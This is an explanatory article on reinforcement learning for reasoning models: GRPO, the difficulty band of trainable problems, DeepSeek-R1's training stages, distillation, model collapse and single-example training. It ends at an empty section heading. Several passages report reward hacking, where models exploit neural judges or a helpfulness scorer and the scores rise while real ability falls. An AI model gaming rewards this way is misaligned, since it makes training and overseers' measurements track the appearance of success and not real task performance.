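# Do reasoning models need new training data, or is more compute enough?

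## How reasoning models learn, and the claim that they can supply their own data

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI made the idea widely known with o1-preview in September 2024 and followed it with o3. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and described the training in some detail. These models did much better on mathematics and programming than the language models they were built from, and much of the gain came from practice. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check grades the attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

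People disagree about what this practice needs. If a model can learn from its own successes, a developer may need little more than extra computing power to continue training it. But if practice requires a steady supply of new problems and reliable ways to grade the answers, someone has to find or make them, and they may run short.

### From text to practice

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, through the model and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model can continue a proof or a program plausibly and will sometimes get a hard problem right, but pre-training teaches it to imitate the text, whether or not the text is correct.

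Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes afterwards. Its raw material is the task, meaning a problem together with the check that grades it. In mathematics the check usually compares the model's final answer with a stored one, and in programming it runs the model's code against test cases. Whatever does the deciding is the verifier, and one complete attempt at a task is a rollout. The loop runs like this:

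1. The training program draws a batch of tasks.
2. The current model writes a group of rollouts for each task. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The verifier grades each rollout, typically 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
4. The program compares each rollout with the others in its group. It then shifts the parameters so that the better ones become more probable and the worse ones less.
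5. The updated model starts on the next batch.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 graded attempts in total. Training at this stage included no worked solutions. The reward depended on the final answer and a simple output format, and the reasoning could take any form.

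### What the model learns from a group

Step 4 needs a rule for "better", and the common one is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network and takes the average of the group as the yardstick. Each rollout gets an advantage:

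advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the four correct rollouts more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. The scores sum to zero across the 16 rollouts.

If all 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 1, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. If all 16 are wrong, the mean is 0 and every advantage is again zero. (The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing about the problem from these attempts, even though the developer spent compute generating 16 long answers.

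Mixed groups also differ in how strongly they update the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of a task's update is the standard deviation of its group's rewards. That is 0.5 at an even split, but only about 0.12 with one success in 64. The lone success still gets a large advantage, equal to the square root of the ratio of wrong attempts to correct ones, which here is √63, or nearly 8. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that if the model reached the right answer by luck, the update still strongly reinforces whatever it wrote. The same applies to a false accept, a wrong attempt that the verifier rewards, so each false accept does the most damage on the hardest tasks.

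### The band of useful difficulty

Call p the model's pass rate on a task, the share of its rollouts that are correct. With 64 independent rollouts, all succeed with probability p^64 and all fail with probability (1 − p)^64. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − p^64 − (1 − p)^64

*CoScale-RL* (2026) multiplies the general form of this expression by the group size to count how many rollouts carry any signal on average. Worked out for three common group sizes, the chance of a mixed group is:

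| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

Even with 64 attempts per problem, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, a model nearly always learns nothing from a problem it solves once in a thousand tries. It usually learns something from a problem it solves once in fifty tries, and a little under half the time from one it solves 99 times in a hundred. The model learns from a task only while the task is neither too hard nor too easy for it, which is why laboratories that buy tasks specify pass rates.

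More compute can widen the range of pass rates that a model can learn from, because larger groups of rollouts are more likely to be mixed, with both correct and incorrect answers. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that most groups of eight are unanimous when the pass rate is below 8.3%. The same calculation for groups of 64 gives about 1.1%. An even chance of a mixed group takes about 690 rollouts at a pass rate of one in a thousand and about 690,000 at one in a million, and no number is enough for a problem the model never solves.

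Tasks also become too easy to learn from as the model improves. In *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, the share of problems that the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training, so each batch held fewer problems it could learn from. DAPO therefore discards problems on which the attempts all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. Adding this step to the system's other changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that when every problem gets the same small number of attempts, this filter discards most of the hard problems along with the easy ones, which narrows training to problems of medium difficulty when the model most needs harder ones. It instead gives more attempts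 to the problems that need them.

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (October 2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from widely used open training sets and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. The model solved 12.2% of the problems on some attempts but not others, failed every attempt on 6.3%, and solved the remaining 81% or so every time. Most of the collection had therefore become too easy for this model. Training on the full collection raised the model's average over eight mathematics benchmarks by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8.

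Those shares depend on the number of attempts, here eight. By the table above, a task with a 99% pass rate looks fully solved in about nine out of ten groups of eight attempts, so larger groups would make some of the tasks this count excludes usable. The shares also depend on the model and on how long it may write. Of the problems that a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did not always solve, 32.3% moved between the never-solved, mixed and always-solved classes when one target model was swapped for another. Raising gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the never-solved share from 33.1% to 10.6%. Many problems that seemed too hard only needed more tokens than the limit allowed, so more compute helped where one might have thought easier problems were needed.

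Some problems that a model always fails are nearly within its reach. Lu and colleagues took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed on every attempt and added a simpler, related problem with its worked solution to each prompt. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once. A successor that already knew the missing step could presumably learn from such problems without the added example. As a model improves, its old tasks become too easy to learn from, but it can start learning from harder ones if someone has them available.

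Developers may be able to get more out of problems that a model already solves on every attempt. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a method that returns these problems to training by building wrong attempts for them, so that each group of attempts again contains both right and wrong answers. By step 80 of one run, the pool of solved problems had grown by 443, and accuracy on AIME 2025 had risen from 22% to 33%. The paper presents this as a preliminary experiment, and one short run doesn't show how many times a developer can reuse the same problem and still improve the model.

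A run can also stall for reasons other than a shortage of tasks. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned copies of a small programming model on the same worked solutions for different lengths of time, then gave every copy identical reinforcement learning. The copy fine-tuned longest started with the highest pass rate, 18.7% against 15.1% for the one fine-tuned shortest, but ended up worst. Its best pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct) was 0.48, against 0.81. Aphale and Liu attribute this to long imitation making the model's attempts nearly identical, so that the attempts in a group all passed or all failed. More problems of the same kind would probably not have helped the copies that did badly. A larger model with much higher pass rates showed no such reversal.

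### Four things called "new data"

The argument over whether reasoning models need new data is confused because "new data" can mean four different things, and a developer can have plenty of one but too little of another.

The most familiar kind of training data is the text used for pre-training. Fears about the internet "running out" are usually about this text, and reasoning training adds little to the demand for it. The analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from later training alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is right, a company can improve its models considerably without new pre-training text.

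The DAPO team collected the problems for its model to attempt from the web and official competition pages, with some manual annotation, and ended up with 17,000. Each problem is short, but it has to be correct, different from the others, and at a difficulty the model can learn from.

Before reasoning models, developers paid people to write solutions, meaning the reasoning that leads from a problem to its answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions in huge numbers, and this is the part of the process that can run on compute.

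Checking a solution in mathematics usually requires an answer that somebody worked out beforehand, and even then it takes effort to get a program to compare the two correctly. The DAPO team worried that their checker would misread roots and fractions, so they had a language model rewrite questions to make every answer a whole number. If the original answer was (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c. DeepSeek decided against using neural networks as judges for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. Exploiting a flaw in the check to earn reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

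DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without human solutions, but it still needed text, questions and reference answers from outside the model. People may therefore describe the same run as either "training without human data" or heavily supervised.

### Gwern's claim

In January 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen argued in an online comment that most discussion of o1 had missed its purpose. He thought such a model was worth more to its developer as a source of training data for the next model than as a product. Every problem o1 solves becomes a data point for o3. Even if o1 takes a long time to reach the right answer, the developer can cut the dead ends out of the transcript and train a successor on the clean version. The successor's first attempts at such problems are then better.

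He had a reason for expecting the cycle to repeat. Letting a fixed model search longer improves its answers at once, but the gains flatten, and after that the search needs a smarter model to guide it. The search has by then produced the material for building one. Even a short effective search, he noted, can match the performance of a model hundreds or thousands of times larger, so its transcripts are a little like data from a future model. From outside, the process would look much like the old one: chips and electricity go into a data centre, and some months later a better model comes out. The public might see only the small, cheap models that the laboratory distils from it, that is, trains on its outputs. (He thought that releasing the strongest version to customers brought OpenAI little usable data.)

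He compared this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero looked ahead from a position, found a better move than its network would have picked without looking ahead, and trained the network to pick that move immediately. It then repeated the process with the improved network. Researchers call this kind of loop expert iteration. AlphaZero kept improving for a long time, and eventually the network played at roughly professional strength without looking ahead.

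The comparison with Go fits solutions very well. It fits the other three less well, because Go supplies them automatically. Every game produces new positions, and the rules determine the winner without error. The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace and the games stay evenly matched, which is where the training signal is largest. A file of competition problems has none of these properties, and it stays the same size and difficulty while the model improves.

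A reader accepted the idea of keeping the transcripts that end in the correct answer, but asked Gwern how the developer knows the correct answer and where the question comes from. The reader suspected that people had written both. If so, people would have to keep writing harder ones, and no amount of added compute would let a model solve problems far beyond what anyone can annotate. Others in the discussion replied that a model could judge the individual steps, but this leaves open how that model would know which steps are correct.

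Gwern's position was more cautious than the slogan people took from it. He wrote that AlphaZero cannot cheat the Go simulator, but most domains have no such check. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can guarantee that a proof is valid but cannot tell a valuable theorem from an ugly and pointless one, so he expected the approach to level off. He also cautioned that until someone saw far transfer, meaning skill that carries over to tasks unlike the training tasks, o1-style training might turn out to be a one-time boost to benchmark scores, after which progress would return to its usual pace. He said he was trying to work out why OpenAI's staff seemed so confident. On balance, he thought they were probably wrong about how far the gains would generalise, though he added that mastering mathematics and code alone would still be an enormous advance.

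### Epoch's two limits

In May 2025 Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, examined how far reasoning training could scale. Most of his analysis concerns compute. OpenAI had shown a chart on which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, and the two models were released only four months apart. He took the tenfold figure to refer to compute for the reasoning stage, since a model with as little total compute as the chart's lowest points would have solved hardly any AIME problems.

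Reasoning compute can grow that fast only from a small base. The best public yardstick was DeepSeek-R1. A colleague of You's had estimated that its reinforcement learning stage took about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and cost around $1 million, using about 20% as much compute as pre-training its base model. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 operations in total, over 100 times as many. If reasoning compute grows tenfold every four months while total training compute grows fourfold a year, reasoning compute will reach the total in about eleven months. After that it cannot grow faster than the total, so its growth has to drop to roughly fourfold a year. You's conclusion was that progress might slow at the same point.

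The starting point is uncertain, as You said himself. OpenAI had not disclosed o1's absolute compute, and two other reasoning models with public figures had used far less than R1, partly because they began by imitating transcripts from stronger models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also now puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year, which makes the meeting point a few weeks later and growth afterwards somewhat faster. This leaves the overall argument intact, but the argument is about speed, and someone who agrees with Gwern that compute is enough could accept all of it.

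You's other limit, a possible shortage of training problems, conflicts with Gwern's picture. More chips do not help without problems to practise on, and in You's words, "there isn't an unlimited set of suitable problems out there". He thought it might be hard to find, write or generate enough diverse ones, but he did not estimate how many exist or how fast training uses them up. He was also unsure how well the training would carry over to fuzzier work outside mathematics and code. He still thought it very likely that reasoning models could improve beyond o3.

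Lu and colleagues' count provides part of the missing estimate. They found that about one in eight of 78,000 public mathematics problems still gave a strong open model something to learn from. This supports You on finding problems, though a laboratory's private stock may look quite different. Their results on generating problems point the other way. They used other models to break hard problems into simpler parts and build new problems from variants of those parts, then kept the ones that gpt-oss-120b solved on some attempts and failed on others. Training on these raised gpt-oss-120b's benchmark average by 8.6 points, compared with 5.8 for the best selection from the existing collection. However, the new problems were built from human-made ones, and the models that wrote them were stronger than the model trained on them.

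## DeepSeek-R1: training on a model's own accepted solutions

Gwern expected developers to train each reasoning model on the problems its predecessor had solved. DeepSeek did this while building R1 and published sample counts, scores and costs for most of the steps. The idea was already a few years old, and two earlier experiments had shown its limits.

### Two earlier loops

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question. They kept only the attempts that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned GPT-J to imitate them. The improved model then tried the questions again. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

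As in reinforcement learning, the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right, so progress ends when it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues tried to get around this by giving the model the correct answer to each question it had failed, as a hint, and asking for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and added the reasoning to the training data. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the hints raised the share of questions used for training from 70% to 87%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and even after dozens of rounds the model was learning from less than 29% of the problems.

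New problems did help in an arithmetic experiment. Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J on sums of up to five digits, then added longer ones at the twentieth round. The model quickly improved on the original lengths and solved many sums of nine and ten digits, which were not in its training data.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop, called ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection. The program kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data, and then retrained the base model. The largest model scored 41% on unseen problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On a set of 2,342 programming problems, the second round made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems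 kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspected that the model was overfitting to a small set. The model had also found correct solutions to only about 5,000 of the 7,500 mathematics problems, so the remaining third added no training data.

Other results from the same work support training on the model's own solutions. On those 5,000 problems, training on one model-written solution per problem worked better than training on one human-written solution per problem. Repeating the loop also worked better than sampling more solutions in one round, as a single round with three times as many solutions reached only 40.3%. Pass@k usually improved most at k = 1, so the main benefit was that the model more often solved a problem on its first attempt.

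### R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from a far stronger base model, the 671-billion-parameter V3-Base, and used reinforcement learning before any imitation. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its pass rate on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Part of the improvement came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

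People had written most of the problems. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them generated by programs. The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek left out proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them.

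Much of the checking also relied on people's earlier work. Contest websites do not publish their test cases, so for 7,655 programming problems DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate tests. To find out which tests were good, DeepSeek needed people's old contest submissions, both correct and faulty. It ran the submissions against the tests, dropped any test that gave wrong results on correct submissions, and kept tests that caught faulty ones.

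The solutions were mostly R1-Zero's own, but R1-Zero may have benefited indirectly from other companies' models. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3-Base's pre-training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add such text on purpose.

The run did not test what happens when problems run out. DeepSeek describes the 10,400 steps as 1.6 passes through the data, so each question came up only once or twice. (At 32 questions a step, that implies about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number in the published list. The paper's figures do not explain the gap.)

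### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore used it to produce training data for a more usable model, and measured the result after each stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After starter set | After first reinforcement run | After accepted solutions | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
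| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

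To build the starter set, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each of a few thousand questions and kept the readable ones that reached the right answer. Annotators rewrote some of these in a natural first-person style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the set. The resulting model scored 59.0 on AIME, lower than R1-Zero, and DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. The score is still far above the 15.6 that R1-Zero started from, so fine-tuning on a few thousand solutions transferred much of what R1-Zero had learned.

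DeepSeek next used reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language, which brought the AIME score back up to 74.0. It then sampled several solutions per question from this model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000. Fixed rules graded some of the solutions, and where rules were not enough, DeepSeek-V3 compared the solution with a reference answer. DeepSeek also added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, some of them from V3's training data. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of the combined set, and science and logic together made up under 3%.

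DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the 800,000 examples, rather than continuing to train the model that had written these solutions, which is very close to what Gwern described. The new model scored 78.1 on AIME, compared with 74.0 for its predecessor, and was also slightly better on Codeforces. AIME has only 30 problems, so four points is little more than one problem, and the 200,000 other examples may have helped. But the new model had not yet done any reinforcement learning, so imitation had been enough to match its predecessor's gains on these tests.

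It was also cheap. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, producing the fine-tuning data cost about $10,000, out of $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took $202,000. (The total is under a third of the $1 million that Epoch AI used for R1's reinforcement learning alone. On Josh You's growth rates, a starting point that much lower would delay the slowdown he predicted by two or three months.)

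The last stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. For ordinary requests, where there is no answer to check, DeepSeek trained other models to score helpfulness and safety. It used those scores only in the final 400 steps, because longer training against the helpfulness score led to reward hacking. The score kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces problems.

The first and last columns of the table matter most for Gwern's argument. After two rounds of training on recycled solutions and two rounds of reinforcement learning, R1 was about two points better than R1-Zero on AIME, four points worse on GPQA and nine points worse on the Chinese olympiad. On hard mathematics and science, the recycling mostly recovered what R1-Zero could already do. The large improvements were in programming and general requests, and DeepSeek credits part of the gain on Aider to new software engineering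 examples.

R1 is not quite a fair test of training on a model's own accepted solutions, because DeepSeek wanted a readable, versatile model rather than the highest possible mathematics score. The first reinforcement learning run for R1 also limited answers to half the length of R1-Zero's final limit. Still, in the published results, this kind of training never produced a model that did much better than its predecessor on the same kind of problem.

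Recycling also did little for tasks the model had hardly trained on. R1 solved 49.2% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on these tasks because they take a long time to grade, so there were few good solutions to recycle.

### Passing solutions to smaller models

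DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. It also took a base model of 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it the way it had trained R1-Zero, for more than 10,000 steps. That allows a direct comparison at one size:

| Benchmark | Direct reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
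|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The small model learned far more from R1's successful solutions than from its own. Singh and colleagues had found the same with PaLM 2, where the smaller model improved more when trained on the larger model's solutions than on its own. They thought this was probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions. If so, this is another effect of leaving unsolved problems out of the training data.

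Distillation can therefore save a developer a lot of computing if a stronger model already exists. A company trying to improve the world's strongest model has no better one to distill. DeepSeek similarly thought that further advances might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also improve distilled models beyond what they learned by imitating R1. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version of distilled R1 averaged 42.9 across twelve benchmarks. AceReason-7B and Skywork-7B, which other groups had built from that model by reinforcement learning, averaged 52.9 and 51.6.

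### Which questions, and which teacher

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments for a project called OpenThoughts to find out what makes a good set of solutions for a model to imitate. They changed one step of the data preparation at a time, usually fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples, and compared the results on eight benchmarks.

The source of the questions mattered a lot. R1 wrote all the solutions in this part of the work, yet the best set of programming questions led to an average score of 38.8 and the worst, a collection of database queries, to 21.6. Combining the two best programming sources gave 41.3, but mixing sixteen gave 36.4. Choosing harder questions instead of random ones raised scores by about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code. Whether a person or a language model had written the questions made little difference. The best model-written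 mathematics set led to a score of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, and the best human-written set led to 58.5.

A developer can also use fewer questions by training on several solutions to each one. For the same number of examples, sixteen solutions per question worked about as well as one solution each for many more questions. The final collection has 1.2 million examples but only about 75,000 questions. This supports Gwern's position because compute can produce the extra solutions, though someone still has to find 75,000 good questions.

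The best teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, even though it scored 23 points below R1 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam, and was also weaker on other tests. Students trained on its solutions to programming questions averaged 44.2, compared with 42.3 for R1's solutions and 29.0 for those of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Guha and colleagues do not establish why QwQ-32B taught better, but a developer evidently can't pick a teacher by its benchmark scores.

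Using these choices, they trained OpenThinker3-7B, which averaged 55.3 on the twelve benchmarks, 12.4 points more than distilled R1 at the same size. The true gap may be smaller, because they measured distilled R1 at 33.2 on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek had reported 49.1. Some of the difference between those two scores probably comes from how each group ran the test.

Contrary to common assumptions about recycling, Guha and colleagues found no way of filtering solutions that clearly beat keeping all of them. Gwern had expected developers to cut the dead ends out of a transcript before training on it. Guha and colleagues did not edit transcripts, but when they kept only the shortest solutions, the mathematics average was 63.7, against 64.8 for a random selection, a difference within the margin of error. When they removed solutions that a GPT model judged to be wrong, the average fell to 61.4.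 These results concern imitation. They did not study data for reinforcement learning, where a wrong verdict changes what the model is rewarded for.

### The objection from model collapse

Many people expect a model trained on model-written text to get worse. The best-known evidence is from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Quality fell, and rare material disappeared first. This happens partly because of sampling. If one text in a thousand contains some unusual idea, a sample of a thousand texts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that learns only from that sample can't recover it. Errors also build up, since each model learns to reproduce its predecessor's mistakes.

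Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this happens when each generation's data replaces the last. They compared replacement with adding the new data to everything collected before, including the original human data. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When data accumulates, each generation's data is a smaller share of the total, so the error it adds shrinks as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its first value after any number of generations. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much milder.

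Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when a verifier can filter synthetic data well enough to train simple classifiers on it. They then tested filtering on calculating matrix eigenvalues and summarising news. In both tasks, training on unfiltered model output caused collapse, and selecting the output with a verifier prevented it, even when the verifier made mistakes. Filtering didn't help in OpenThoughts, but that doesn't refute this result, because Guha and colleagues copied a strong teacher only once, so errors couldn't build up over generations.

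DeepSeek's procedure was very different from the one Shumailov and colleagues studied. It had only two rounds of imitation, and both started from V3-Base, which had learned from ordinary web pages and books. DeepSeek used reference answers from outside the model to choose which reasoning solutions to keep. Singh and colleagues had compared starting again each round with continuing from the previous round's model. Continuing gave similar scores on the programming problems used in training, but clearly worse scores on a different programming test.

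A check on the final answer cannot bring back a correct method that the model has stopped using, and it accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. When Zelikman and colleagues made GPT-J's attempts more random to collect a wider range of solutions, more of the accepted attempts had the right answer for the wrong reasons. In the arithmetic task, the working that the model learned to write gradually became nonsensical and its progress stalled, even though every example it trained on had passed the check.

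## Long training on a fixed set of problems: how far compute alone goes

DeepSeek's long run used each question only once or twice, but several other groups have kept the problems fixed and added compute, in the most extreme case training on a single problem.

### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, worked mostly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. They filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem and had the model attempt each copy eight times, for 1,024 attempts per step. Training on one of the best problems raised the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score. The average over six mathematics benchmarks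 rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the single problem and to 35.9% with the larger set.

To find good candidates for training on a single problem, the researchers first trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each had varied. The search therefore needed the larger set, but the choice of problem mattered little. Almost every problem they tried alone added 28 points or more on MATH500. The two exceptions, one with a wrong stored answer and one too hard for the model, still added 18 and 9 points respectively.

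One of the best problems asks how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got every step right until the last, which is to take the cube root of 2,048. The root is about 12.70, and the model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts. The stored answer was 12.8, which it gave in 6.3%. The model was therefore practising on a problem it could already do, against an answer that was slightly off. Wang and colleagues then changed the stored answer and trained again, recording the best MATH500 score of each run:

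| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| Stored answer 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Correct answer, 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Wrong answer the model sometimes gives, 4 | 57.0 |
| Wrong answer the model never gives | 64.4 |
| No reward, only a push towards varied output | 63.4 |

The 27-point gain in the last row came from the entropy term alone. This small term in the training rule pushes the model to vary its output whether or not the answers are right. When the stored answer is one the model never gives, all attempts fail and the entropy term again produces most of the gain, which is why the two bottom rows are so close. Some of the gain came from the model learning to finish with an answer in the expected format. Wang and colleagues think learning the format explains much of the improvement from many single problems and from the full set, although the sail problem clearly produced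 gains beyond that.

The model kept improving on benchmarks after it had learned its one training problem. Accuracy on the problem approached 100% before step 100. In a run on a geometry problem, the benchmark average rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Training could continue because the model still failed occasionally. At a pass rate of 99%, about ten of the 128 groups of attempts in each step would contain a wrong answer. The entropy term helps keep the attempts varied, and without it the gains were small after about step 150. After 1,400 steps, or well over a million attempts, the model began to surround its working on the sail problem with gibberish in several languages, but it still answered the test questions normally and scored 74% on MATH500.

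*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result beyond mathematics. It reports that training on a single synthetic problem, built to combine several subjects, improved reasoning more than training on larger datasets did.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues kept the training problems but removed the information from the reward. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rewarding attempts at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1.

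Training on a problem about wind and sails improved the model in all seven subject areas that MATH500 covers, although the problem contains very little information about number theory. The model must have acquired most of this ability in pre-training but used it unreliably until then. Researchers often describe such training as eliciting an ability rather than teaching one.

It is less clear why random rewards elicit anything, since rewards for good and bad attempts should cancel out. One explanation is clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a 2% chance can rise only to 2.4%, while a token with a 90% chance can rise to 100%. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to do, and Qwen's mathematics models tend to reason in a style resembling computer code, which helps them solve problems. A competing explanation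 is that this bias is too small to matter and that the strength of the starting model matters more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's output is.

The prompt also affects the results of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. An instruction can prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

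Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data may have included the test problems. Given 60% of the text of each MATH500 problem, the 7-billion-parameter version reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination. If a model has memorized the test, almost any training that makes it answer more confidently could raise its score. According to *Checking the Checkers*, most of the gain from random rewards vanished on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards gave stable improvements on an uncontaminated benchmark. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

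Results on Qwen alone can therefore make problems and checks look less important than they are. Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the sail problem alone raised the model's MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it to 43.2%. One problem again did at least as well as the full set, but the full set had improved the score by only 2.4 percentage points.

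A small Qwen model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved more when it trained on more problems. Training on one problem raised its benchmark average by 6.9 points, and training on sixteen raised it by 10.5. On AMC 2023, an American school competition, the model scored 71.6% after training on one problem and 80.6% after training on all 1,209. Once a model reasons well, there is presumably less untapped ability for training to bring out, and the number of problems starts to matter.

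### Reusing a few thousand problems

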